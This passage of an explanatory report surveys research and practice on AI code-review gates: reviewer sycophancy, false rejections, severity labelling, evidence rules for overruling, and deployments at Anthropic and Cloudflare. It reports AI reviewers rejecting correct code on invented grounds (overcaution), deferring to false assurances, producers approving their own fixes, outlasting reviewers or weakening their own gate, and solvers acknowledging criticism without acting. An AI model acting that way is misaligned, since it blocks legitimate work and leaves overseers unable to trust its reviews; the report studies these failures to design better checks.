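To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the whole program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. When they controlled for these three behaviors, the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9, and the gain from the safety lead from 26.4 to 6.4. The gain from the specification barely changed, so the specification probably just made the coders more cautious. In the news task, the three behaviors explained little of the single agent's advantage.

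The sepsis score is the share of sepsis patients the program catches, so a program that treats everyone would score 100%. In 31% of the runs, the program caught every sepsis patient, which is easiest to do by also treating many healthy ones. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team with both measures scored about 25 points higher than the single agent it was supposed to match. Much of the improvement may therefore come from caution. Running the whole program does at least give a safety lead new information that could improve its judgment, which a written warning doesn't.

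Caution can raise the score in the news task too. The program had to list 50 articles, but the score treated any missing article as free of misinformation, so a shorter list could score higher. Srinivasan and colleagues excluded only the runs with 35 articles or fewer. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so a team could also raise its score by giving less weight to popularity. A higher score may therefore reflect different priorities. The safety lead alone had almost no effect in this task.

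The sepsis result suggests that at least one agent in a gate should test the finished system instead of only reviewing its parts. In the refund case, this agent would simulate a lost reply and count the payments. But a safety lead that can edit any file is also a producer. If it repairs the loop and then approves its own repair, it may be as lenient as the models that Khullar and colleagues tested on work from the models' own sessions. A reviewer in a fresh context should check the repair.

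### Training reviewers not to defer

Kumarappan and Mujoo's *Not Just RLHF* found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common explanation for sycophancy, isn't its only cause. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kinds they prefer. The paper compared base models, which haven't had this training, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models across four families. Both kinds gave up right answers under pressure from other agents in the same way, and the later training partly reduced the problem. The results therefore don't support choosing a base model as a reviewer to avoid sycophancy.

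Kumarappan and Mujoo trace the effect to a group of middle layers that combine information about how a message is presented and how strongly the other agents agree. A team could try to alter those layers directly if it runs an open model, but not if it uses a model hosted by a company.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a code reviewer not to defer and then measures both hits and false alarms. CONSENSAGENT does involve training, but it trains a model to rewrite questions and doesn't train the debaters. Christian and Mazor did not train models to use blinded copies, which they leave for future work.

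Such training could easily teach a reviewer to object rather than judge. If every training example pairs a defective change with a false assurance, and the model is rewarded for rejecting it, the model can earn every reward by rejecting any change that comes with an assurance, without reading the code.

To prevent this, the trainer could use four versions of each change. For the refund code, these would be the broken loop and the repaired one, each with and without the sentence about retries. The model would earn a reward only for the right verdict. The sentence would then not help predict the right verdict, so the model would have to follow the key.

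The trainer could test the result on four versions of changes that the model hasn't seen. If the assurance no longer affects hits or false alarms, but the model still misses half of the defects, the training has removed the deference without making the model better at finding them. A team could use the same test on a new instruction or a devil's advocate, without training anything.

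## Experiments on false alarms, severity and the power to block

A reviewer that no longer defers to the producer can still reject correct code. The earlier calculations assumed, for illustration, that each reviewer does so 10% of the time. Measured rates range from 2% to 92%, depending on the model, the prompt and, to a surprising extent, whether the code labelled correct really was correct.

### Invented reasons for rejecting code

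Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, call this habit overcorrection. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of a set of short Python tasks from HumanEval and two similar collections, MBPP and QuixBugs. Five models read one program at a time and judged, without running it, whether it met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a fix.

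GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it also had to write a fix. It caught slightly more bugs with these added requirements. On MBPP, asking for both an explanation and a fix removed nearly all of its 19 wrong approvals but added 267 wrong rejections. Mistral Small, by contrast, rejected fewer correct HumanEval programs when it had to explain, and accepted more buggy ones.

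Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by the main reason the model gave. Four reasons made up 87% of them:

| Reason | Share | What the model claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The method is wrong or lacks a step, often without an example |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The code breaks a rule that nobody had set |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | A limit is off by one, though it is right |
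| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code fails a requirement that the model misunderstood |

Complaints about style and speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore them would prevent few false alarms. Requiring the reviewer to give an input on which the code fails would probably help more, because a reviewer with only a vague sense that the logic is wrong could not provide one. A reviewer of the refund change could still meet this requirement by describing a lost reply followed by two payments.

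### The replication and its faulty answer key

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and also checked the programs being reviewed. The tests released for MBPP contained checks but never ran them, so all 533 supposedly correct programs passed, along with 252 buggy ones. Only 91 of the 533 programs were distinct, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times.

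Farrag removed the programs that failed stronger tests, then looked more closely at those that reviewers had rejected. Another 79 "correct" programs turned out to be defective, and in many cases a reviewer had named the actual defect.

| Correct programs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, five models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
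| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, further defects removed | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The longer prompt raised false alarms in every row, but by far less in the replication. The models, their settings and the way Farrag accessed them all changed between the top two rows, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to better models. The audited rows also include Java programs. The figures in the bottom row may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for hidden defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected.

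The newer models accepted only about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt. The measure d′ describes how well a reviewer separates defective code from sound code. Calculated from the averages in the bottom row, it is about 4 for both prompts, compared with 1.4 for the short prompt and 1.1 for the long one in the original study. Asking for a fix therefore seems mostly to make a good reviewer a little stricter.

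The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. On the audited labels, with the long prompt, GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4% of correct programs and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku.

The longer prompt caused more false alarms, but it also produced useful explanations and fixes. When reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanation identified the planted bug 99.5% of the time, as judged by other models, and their fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. But when they rejected a program labeled correct, 17.5% of their fixes failed the tests or didn't run. A gate that uses only the verdict doesn't need the explanation and should use the short prompt. If the producer will act on the review, the longer prompt may well be worth the extra false alarms, provided that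 somebody tests the fix.

A reviewer that can run code may still test the wrong thing. Farrag gave a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra permission to run the HumanEval programs. It accepted no buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labeled correct. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own rewrite of the program, which doesn't show whether the submitted version is broken. A gate should run the reviewer's failing example on the code as submitted.

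Jin and Chen do something similar with a filter that runs both the original program and the reviewer's fix. If the two behave the same, or if the fix breaks something, the filter overturns the rejection. In their experiment, this reduced the average false-rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. In the replication, the filter overturned 62 of 195 false rejections, but in 11 cases it also released a buggy program that the reviewer had correctly rejected. The filter needs good tests, which a gate may not have for new behavior.

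### How many rejections are wrong

A developer who gets a rejection wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. This depends on the reviewer's error rates and also on how many changes are defective to begin with. If q is the share of defective changes, h the share of those that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of correct changes that it rejects, then the share of rejections that concern correct code is

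(1 − q) × f / ((1 − q) × f + q × h).

With the explain-and-fix prompt, Farrag's lowest estimates give f = 5.9% and h = 99.2%. Farrag worked out the cases with 10 and 30 defective changes in 100, and the same formula covers a project with only two:

| Defective changes, of 100 | Correct changes rejected | Defective changes rejected | Rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 74% |
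| 10 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 34.7% |
| 30 | 4.1 | 29.8 | 12.1% |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows. Raising the number of defective changes from 10 to 30 triples the number of justified rejections, while the number of correct changes the reviewer could wrongly reject falls only from 90 to 70. The share of rejections that are wrong drops because there are more real defects to find.

So as a team's coding agent improves, the same reviewer will be wrong in a growing share of its rejections, and developers may conclude that the reviewer has got worse. Blocking can still be sensible. If a false block wastes two hours, the cost formula favors blocking for any defect that would lose more than about one hour when 10% of changes are defective, or more than about six hours when 2% are.

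These shares depend heavily on the answer key. With the audited labels, before Farrag removed the further defects, 59.2% of rejections would be wrong at a defect rate of 10%, and 27.3% at a rate of 30%.

Asking the same reviewer again catches only some of the false alarms. Farrag happened to sample 167 rejections of correct programs twice, and 28 of them, about one in six, became acceptances. The count uses the audited labels, so some of the other 139 were probably justified. Farrag didn't test a gate that required two rejections, which would presumably lose some real findings too.

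### Finding the severe defects

Reviewers caught nearly every bug in these experiments because the programs were short and most of the bugs were planted. They do much worse on real pull requests. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 pull requests that each introduced a bug somebody later fixed. The best of the nine review systems they tested found about a third of the bugs.

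Some models found high-severity bugs more often than medium-severity ones. When GPT-5.2 criticized and revised its own review, it found 45.8% of high-severity bugs and 27.0% of medium ones, and GPT-5-mini had a similar gap. Two smaller open models showed no clear difference. Both GPT models missed more than half of the high-severity bugs, the ones a gate most needs to stop, though stronger models have come out since.

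Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers and not gate merges. The low detection rate is a good reason not to make an agent the only check, but a weaker reason to stop it from blocking merges, because a gate that stops a third of the bugs is still useful if its objections are usually right.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, used a larger collection of 2,269 real reviews in which the code went back and forth between the producer and reviewers. They averaged the share of known defects that seven models reported:

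| Severity | Share of all defects | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 22.3% | 41% |
| Minor | 24.5% | 40% |
| Normal | 29.7% | 45% |
| Major | 20.2% | 52% |
| Blocker | 2.3% | 42% |
| Critical | 0.9% | 52% |

Models generally found severe defects more often than trivial ones. The researchers' explanation is that severe defects leave clearer traces in the code and the discussion. However, models found "blockers", defects that must be fixed before merging, hardly more often than spelling mistakes. There were few blockers and even fewer critical defects, so the exact rates are uncertain. All of these rates may also be too high, because the models could read the earlier discussion, where people had already raised some of the defects.

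Four programmers then sorted the models' errors by cause. They attributed 6.5% of the misses to sycophancy, 25.1% to forgetting a defect from an earlier round, and 15.2% to assuming that a partial fix was complete. If they are right, eliminating sycophancy would prevent only about one miss in fifteen. But the programmers had to infer the causes from the models' output, and sycophancy may also have caused some of the errors about partial fixes.

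The most common cause of false alarms, at 32.5%, was reporting a defect again after the producer had fixed it. A program could prevent some of these errors by keeping the list of open findings itself and having a reviewer check each one against the current code.

### Whether the labels can carry a threshold

A gate decides whether to block based on the severity label a reviewer gives a defect, which may differ from its real severity. Nobody seems to have compared severity labels from code-reviewing agents with experts' labels on the same findings. The closest evidence comes from security reports.

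In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to rate the severity of 240 reports from Huntr, a site where people report security flaws for a reward. The software's maker and the reporter had already agreed on a CVSS severity score for each flaw. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports, while answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.2%.

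Most errors were overestimates of severity. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example report, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) found the same tendency.

Feng and colleagues suggest a reason for overrated severity that should apply to code review too. A high label needs only one plausible way to do serious damage, whereas a low label requires ruling out everything worse, and reports rarely contain enough information to do that. The eight models are old, but a newer one made the same kind of mistake in a small follow-up. A report showed that someone could change an account's email address without a password. The model inferred a complete account takeover, which the report never claimed, and gave a severity score of 6.1. It gave 4.2 when the report separated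 what the reporter had observed from what they claimed.

Some of the disagreement about severity comes from the experts. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) cites a flaw that the US National Vulnerability Database scored at 8.8 and a security company scored at 5.5. A gate that blocks at "high" would stop the release under the first score and allow it under the second. *From Description to Score* (2025) also describes manual scoring as prone to inconsistency.

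If a reviewer exaggerated the severity of every finding by one level, the team could correct for it by raising the blocking threshold one level. Errors that vary between findings are harder to correct. Suppose 20 of 100 real findings deserve to block, and the reviewer labels 90% of those "high" but also 30% of the other 80. A gate that blocks at "high" then blocks on 18 findings that deserve it and 24 that don't. Raising the threshold to "critical" would stop it from blocking on some of the 24, but also on some of the 18.

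Changing the model can move the threshold without anyone editing the rule. When Feng and colleagues included an example report in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B called two of the 240 flaws critical and GPT-3.5-turbo called 46 critical. The stricter of Loki Mode's two rules blocks on every finding except those labeled low or cosmetic. If code reviewers avoid the label "low" as these models did, that rule would block on nearly everything.

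A gate could instead use narrower questions, such as whether the defect can pay out money or delete data, and a program could work out the label from the answers. This would at least avoid arithmetic errors. Two of the models listed ratings that give a CVSS score of 10.0 but reported 9.8.

### When a reviewer may overrule the producer

A gate can also limit how a reviewer may act on its opinion. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B, on tasks with seven options. The right choice was the option with the best overall result among those that met a fixed constraint. In one task, the model chose a policy for seven people with different preferences, and the policy could not be too far from what one protected person wanted. In another, it chose a set of public projects that had to stay within a budget and reach enough of a protected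 group.

Each proposal was correct (C), violated the constraint (V), or satisfied the constraint but wasn't the best option (U). The reviewer saw the proposal and recommended an option. Under broad authority, the recommendation always replaced the proposal. Under the evidence gate, it did so only if the reviewer supplied figures showing that the proposal violated the constraint and the recommended option didn't, and a program confirmed those figures. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so the reviewer's skill could not explain any difference in results.

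The table shows how much more often the evidence gate ended with the best option than broad authority did, in percentage points:

| Task and model | Correct | Violation | Acceptable, not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policy, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Projects, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

In the policy task, each model with broad authority replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Under the evidence gate they replaced none, because the rule requires reviewers to show that a proposal breaks the constraint, and nobody can truthfully show that of a correct proposal. The rule also prevents reviewers from replacing a second-best proposal with the best one. This made little difference in the policy task, where reviewers rarely found the best option. In the projects task they often did, so the gate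 prevented many improvements.

Which rule works better overall depends on how common each state is. Ali writes π for the share of proposals in a state and δ for the gate's advantage in that state, so the overall advantage is

Δ = π_C × δ_C + π_V × δ_V + π_U × δ_U.

Suppose 80% of proposals are correct, 5% violate the constraint and 15% are acceptable but not best. With Qwen's results on the projects task, the gate's advantage over broad authority is (0.80 × 59.4) − (0.05 × 2.1) − (0.15 × 51.0), or about 40 points. If only 20% are correct and 75% are acceptable but not best, the gate does about 26 points worse. If no proposals violate the constraint, the gate and broad authority break even when 46% of proposals are correct for Qwen and 68% for Mistral.

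Ali also let the reviewer keep the proposal, replace it or pass the decision on. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also kept 19 of the 48 that violated the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model ever passed a decision on. Letting a reviewer keep a proposal or pass the decision on is therefore not a dependable safeguard by itself.

These were small models choosing from tables with a known right answer, so the figures won't carry over to code. Most code gates also block changes without rewriting them, although a producer can still spoil sound code by trying to satisfy an unfounded objection, as in Qiu and Gill's experiment.

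An evidence gate for the refund service could let a reviewer block by supplying a test in which the reply gets lost and two payments go out. An objection that three attempts are too many would count only as advice. The weakness is that somebody has to write down the constraints in advance. If nobody had listed "one refund per order", a reviewer who found the double refund could not block it.

### Whether the producer uses the review

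Blocking a change doesn't ensure that the producer fixes the right thing. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Precise but Uncoupled*, using 4,181 competition mathematics problems and copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b. In one arrangement, a planner, a solver and a reviewer worked in sequence. In another, three equal agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submitting it.

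| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was right more often, but the solver mostly kept its old answer, which also protected it from false alarms. Shared discussion did better overall, although it used about 50% more tokens. The arrangements differed in several ways at once, so the result doesn't show that discussion is better in general, and the debate experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that it is.

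Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism reduced the share of problems it solved to 82.5%, and useful criticism changed its next answer only 17.5% of the time. The solver could follow the instruction by acknowledging the criticism without changing its answer.

Yang and colleagues also put the criticism directly into the solver's working context, and the share of problems solved rose to 86.3%. They see this as a sign that the solver uses criticism more when it is more direct. But useful criticism changed the answer only 22.7% of the time in this version, less than in the original sequence, so something else must have produced at least part of the gain.

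Human producers also reject or ignore many comments. According to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), developers accepted 36.4% of the comments made by the review tool CodeRabbit, though some of the rest may have deserved rejection.

A gate shouldn't count a response such as "fixed" as a fix. If the reviewer's finding came with a failing test, the gate can run that test on the new version. Even if the refund agent acknowledged the problem, its change would stay blocked until a lost reply led to only one payment.

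## Evidence from teams that use AI review

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers plant or collect bugs and count how many a model reports, but never ship the code. A team that uses AI to review its own product also sees what happens after a merge. But it keeps changing its models, prompts and rules, often within the same few months, so it is hard to tell which change made a difference.

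### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes how the team checks that code.

Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review looks for security problems. On this team, an open finding from either review blocks the merge, although findings from the Code Review service that Anthropic sells don't block merges by default.

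The team's diagram of the process shows no minimum severity for blocking. After the vote, agents rank the remaining findings by severity, but the vote probably serves most of the purpose of a blocking threshold, because it removes findings that the voters doubt.

A classifier then estimates how risky the change is, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer who blogs as paddo, a person must always approve changes to some parts of the code, including billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control the automated tests. The refund change would presumably count as billing, so a person would have to approve it however small it looked.

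After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new code first, behind a switch that can quickly turn it off. The team then releases it gradually, which limits the damage from a defect that gets through.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks how many people approve each change, how much they comment and how long changes wait for them. It also tracks the rates of incidents and reverts (merged changes that the team later undoes), because time saved on review is no gain if people spend it on repairs.

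### What the revert figures can show

From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. By this measure, the process evidently coped with the extra volume, but the number of reverts may still have risen. For example, going from 20 reverts in 1,000 merged pull requests to 24 in 2,000 would cut the share by 40%.

The figures don't show how much each layer contributed, because all the layers worked on the same changes. The model that writes the code may also have improved, which would reduce reverts even if the review stayed the same. The introduction of AI review is an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic was already running its reviewer on nearly every pull request in March, when it published *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Improvements to that reviewer after June could have helped.

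A different mix of changes could produce the same fall without any improvement. Suppose a team reverts 5% of its complex changes and 0.5% of its routine ones. With 1,000 of each, it reverts 55 of 2,000, or 2.75%. If agents then help the team produce 3,000 routine changes alongside 1,000 complex ones, it reverts 65 of 4,000, or about 1.6%. The revert rate has dropped by 41%, although each kind of change is as likely to be reverted as before.

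The revert count also misses some defects. The team can disable faulty code or fix it with another change, and neither may count as a revert. Defects in a change merged in late September had only a few weeks to appear before the team published its figures in mid-October.

To measure how much one layer contributes, the team would have to turn it off for a random sample of changes, presumably low-risk ones, and compare their later outcomes with those of changes that went through it. It would be simpler to record which layer first caught each defect, but that wouldn't show whether a later layer would have caught it anyway.

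In spring 2026, Anthropic investigated a bug in how Claude Code handled old sessions. Several human and AI reviews, the automated tests and employees' own use of the product had all failed to catch it, and finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic then ran Code Review again on the responsible pull requests, with access to the other code repositories it needed. It found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

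This case seems to conflict with Kumar's experiment, in which reviewers did best with little surrounding code, but both results can hold because extra code can distract a reviewer from most bugs and still be essential for finding one that arises between two systems. The people running the test also knew there was a bug and which repositories mattered, whereas a reviewer of a new change knows neither. A test on one known bug also can't show how many sound changes the same reviewer would block.

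### Fifty rounds of review

One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), from the news site InfoQ, also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

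Bad luck is unlikely to explain so many rounds. In the earlier example, three reviewers together stopped 27.1% of correct changes. If each round were independent, a correct change would fail three rounds in a row only 2% of the time, and 50 rounds practically never. More likely, the reviewers keep raising the same mistaken objection, or each fix adds new code with new problems. A reviewer that also inspects old code can almost always find something else to report.

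Three rounds therefore seems a reasonable limit, as long as reaching it never counts as approval. Otherwise a producer could get a defective change merged by outlasting the reviewer.

The team often has an agent fix the reviewers' findings. Anthropic now offers a command for this, which Osmani (2026) describes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*. The command opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes the findings it considers valid, and watches for failed tests and new comments for up to seven days. It runs in the developer's own session, so the agent that wrote the code may also decide which criticisms of it are valid. Khullar and colleagues found models lenient in a similar position. However, the command won't commit pending changes to the files that contain the reviewers' instructions, which makes it harder for an agent to weaken its own gate.

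The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer. It keeps a change to the reviewer's prompt, tools or model only if the change raises the reviewer's score on these cases. Few published designs include anything comparable.

However, a test made only of incidents includes only defects that the reviewer at the time missed. A new prompt could catch more of them while missing bugs that the old prompt caught, and a prompt that objects to every change would get a perfect score. To rule out both problems, the team would need to add previously caught bugs and sound changes to the test.

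Even a broad set of tests can miss a drop in quality. In April, after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude Code to keep its answers short. InfoQ (2026) reports that wider tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

### A second model after Claude

Paddo's main objection to the process is that the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer are all Claude, so they may share its blind spots.

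In paddo's setup, another company's model reviews the diff after Claude has reviewed it. Claude then checks each new finding against the code and discards the ones it considers false. Between September 20 and October 27, 2026, paddo logged 51 second-model reviews. Of these, 45 found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real, and 29 found a serious one. Claude discarded about a quarter of the second models' findings.

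In one of the serious bugs, which is similar to the double refund, the program counted a refund twice after a timeout at the payment company Stripe. OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok found this bug independently.

The developer calls the log "a signal, not a benchmark" and lists several reasons for caution:

- Claude did its reviews at medium effort.
- Some of the code changed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs may have been new.
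- One large change supplied 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious bug.
- A small model extracted the counts, and paddo only spot-checked them.

The result does not depend entirely on the large change. Without it, at most 39 reviews remain, and 17 of those found a serious bug, which is at least 44%. But the log's 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, so the 51 reviews amount to far fewer than 51 independent tests.

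The log also doesn't compare the results with a second review by Claude. Any second review can find something that the first missed, and in Song's controlled study, the mixed pair beat two reviews by Claude but did not clearly beat two by GPT-5.4. Claude also judged the findings, and it may have accepted plausible but false ones or dismissed real bugs in its own code. Running Claude again on the same versions of the code, and having a person or a test check all the findings, would resolve most of these doubts.

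Better support for the objection comes from paddo's experiments with models as producers, which replayed real changes from a working codebase. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs. Repeated failures like these are what we would expect from a blind spot. On another change, every model from every company failed, so using a different model doesn't always help.

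### A flaw that more than 80 agents endorsed

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an extreme case of a shared mistake, from a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents reported a flaw in how OpenSSL decrypts certain messages. They claimed that an attacker could send altered messages and gradually learn a secret from differences in the program's replies.

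Agarwal writes that more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the finding, unanimously endorsed it, but the detailed account describes only ten dedicated reviewers confirming it. The finding was false. One session with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, and the two that mattered gave identical replies.

The agents had assumed that a message with valid padding (filler added before encryption) always yields the real key. This is true of the original message. An altered message can also have valid padding by chance, but it yields a wrong key and fails a later check. The attacker gets the same reply as for invalid padding, and so learns nothing.

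Agarwal concludes that adversarial review catches errors of reasoning but can't replace a test, and that agreement among agents shouldn't by itself raise anyone's confidence. The final version of the method has four stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | One agent argues that the flaw is real. Two try to refute it and see only the claim |
| B | Two argue for the flaw and three against, with different amounts of background |
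| C | An agent tests the flaw by running code |
| D | A model from another company criticizes what remains |

Over 31 days and seven targets, agents rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws. A model from another company rejected about five that the earlier stages had accepted. In one project, it also found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude agents had approved. The work led to four officially registered vulnerabilities, so the method can find real flaws.

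The OpenSSL case shows that a large group of adversarial reviewers can fail to expose a false finding, but not how often this happens. The campaign also doesn't show which stage was responsible for its results, because Agarwal worked alone, revised the method along the way and never tested it with a stage removed.

Agarwal's advice to ignore agreement goes too far. It is based on a few striking failures, and Agarwal does not count how often unanimous agents were right. Kohli's unanimous judges were right about 91% of the time, so agreement carries some information.

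Unanimous rejections can be wrong too. Agents rejected a suspected flaw in an image-color library because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, told to search for different inputs, triggered it with 4.8 kilobytes. A gate that let agents dismiss findings by vote would have discarded this flaw.

Tests also need checking. In one case, an agent wrote a test to demonstrate a leak in a library, but the test detected the result of its own calculation instead of anything the library had leaked. Farrag's coding agent made a similar mistake.

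Agarwal's results on severity agree with the experiments. Agents that challenged the CVSS scores lowered them in eight of nine cases, and Feng and colleagues also found that models mostly overrate severity.

### A month of reviews at Cloudflare

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, covers 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (another name for pull requests) between March 10 and April 9. Up to seven specialist AI reviewers examine a change, and a coordinator removes duplicates, filters out doubtful findings and decides the verdict. The models come from several companies. The median review took under four minutes and cost $0.98.

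Cloudflare defines its severity labels more precisely than Loki Mode does. A critical problem will cause an outage or is exploitable, a warning is a measurable regression or concrete risk, and a suggestion is a possible improvement. A critical finding blocks the merge, but one warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't, because the company deliberately favors approval. Developers can override the system by writing "break glass" in a comment, and did so on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%.

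That last figure, the one the company is proudest of, is weak evidence that the blocks were right, because most merge requests were probably never blocked, so there was nothing to override. Cloudflare's breakdown by specialist lists 7,425 critical findings. If each was on a different merge request, developers overrode about 4% of the merge requests with a critical finding. The share would be higher if several findings were on the same merge request, or if repeat reviews counted a finding again.

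Developers can also get past a false alarm without an override, either by making an unnecessary edit or by replying "won't fix", which closes the finding. Accepting that reply may work well when the developers know the code. If the producer is an agent, it means the agent decides whether its own objection to a finding is valid.

Cloudflare doesn't practice blind review. The coordinator's prompt includes information about the merge request, people's comments and its own previous findings, and the specialists read a shared file taken from that prompt. The experiments suggest that this could make reviewers more lenient, but Cloudflare's published counts have no comparison group, so they can't confirm or refute it. The company also doesn't report how many defects the reviewers missed.

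The number of reviewers depends mainly on the size of the change. Changes of ten lines or fewer normally go to one general reviewer and a coordinator on a cheaper model, unless a file looks security-related. Without their test, the seven changed lines of refund code would get the same review as a corrected typo. The Claude Code team's rule for billing is safer here because it depends on what the code does.

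Cloudflare also reports that its reviewers have trouble identifying how a change affects other systems and finding bugs that depend on the timing of events. The double refund depends on both a payment provider's rules and a badly timed timeout, so they could easily miss it.

### How common self-review is

These accounts come from teams that had a result they wanted to publish, whereas surveys reach more ordinary teams. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports that 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organizations consistently apply clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

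CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if managers worry about agents that review their own work. That doesn't make the figures wrong. Even with a random sample of this size, the 47% could be off by about five percentage points, and people who answer a survey on AI review may not be typical.

The 47% also combines very different arrangements. An agent might review its code in the same session that produced it, or a new copy of the model might review it in a fresh context. The experiments give a strong reason to avoid the first and a weaker reason to avoid the second. The survey shows that self-review is common, but it doesn't show how many defects self-review misses.

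In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, and 74% said a person always or usually checks what an AI reviewer flags. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail.

Review records suggest that manual review can involve very little scrutiny. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) analyzed 77,949 merged pull requests and found that 62% of approvals contained no words. A reviewer who wrote nothing may still have read every line, but Reviewsaur also counted 509 approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the diff. Reviewsaur sells a tool meant to make reviewers read more carefully, so it has a commercial interest in these findings.

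CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If someone ships risky changes without asking for review, that person's changes go to a human reviewer until their record improves. Gill would also send any change to payment logic to an engineer responsible for that area, regardless of who wrote the change.

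Few organizations could copy this system yet, because only 22% of respondents said their organization tracks defects that reach production, and 24% said it tracks no review metrics. Without records of production defects, a team can count its reviewer's findings but cannot tell how many defects the reviewer missed.
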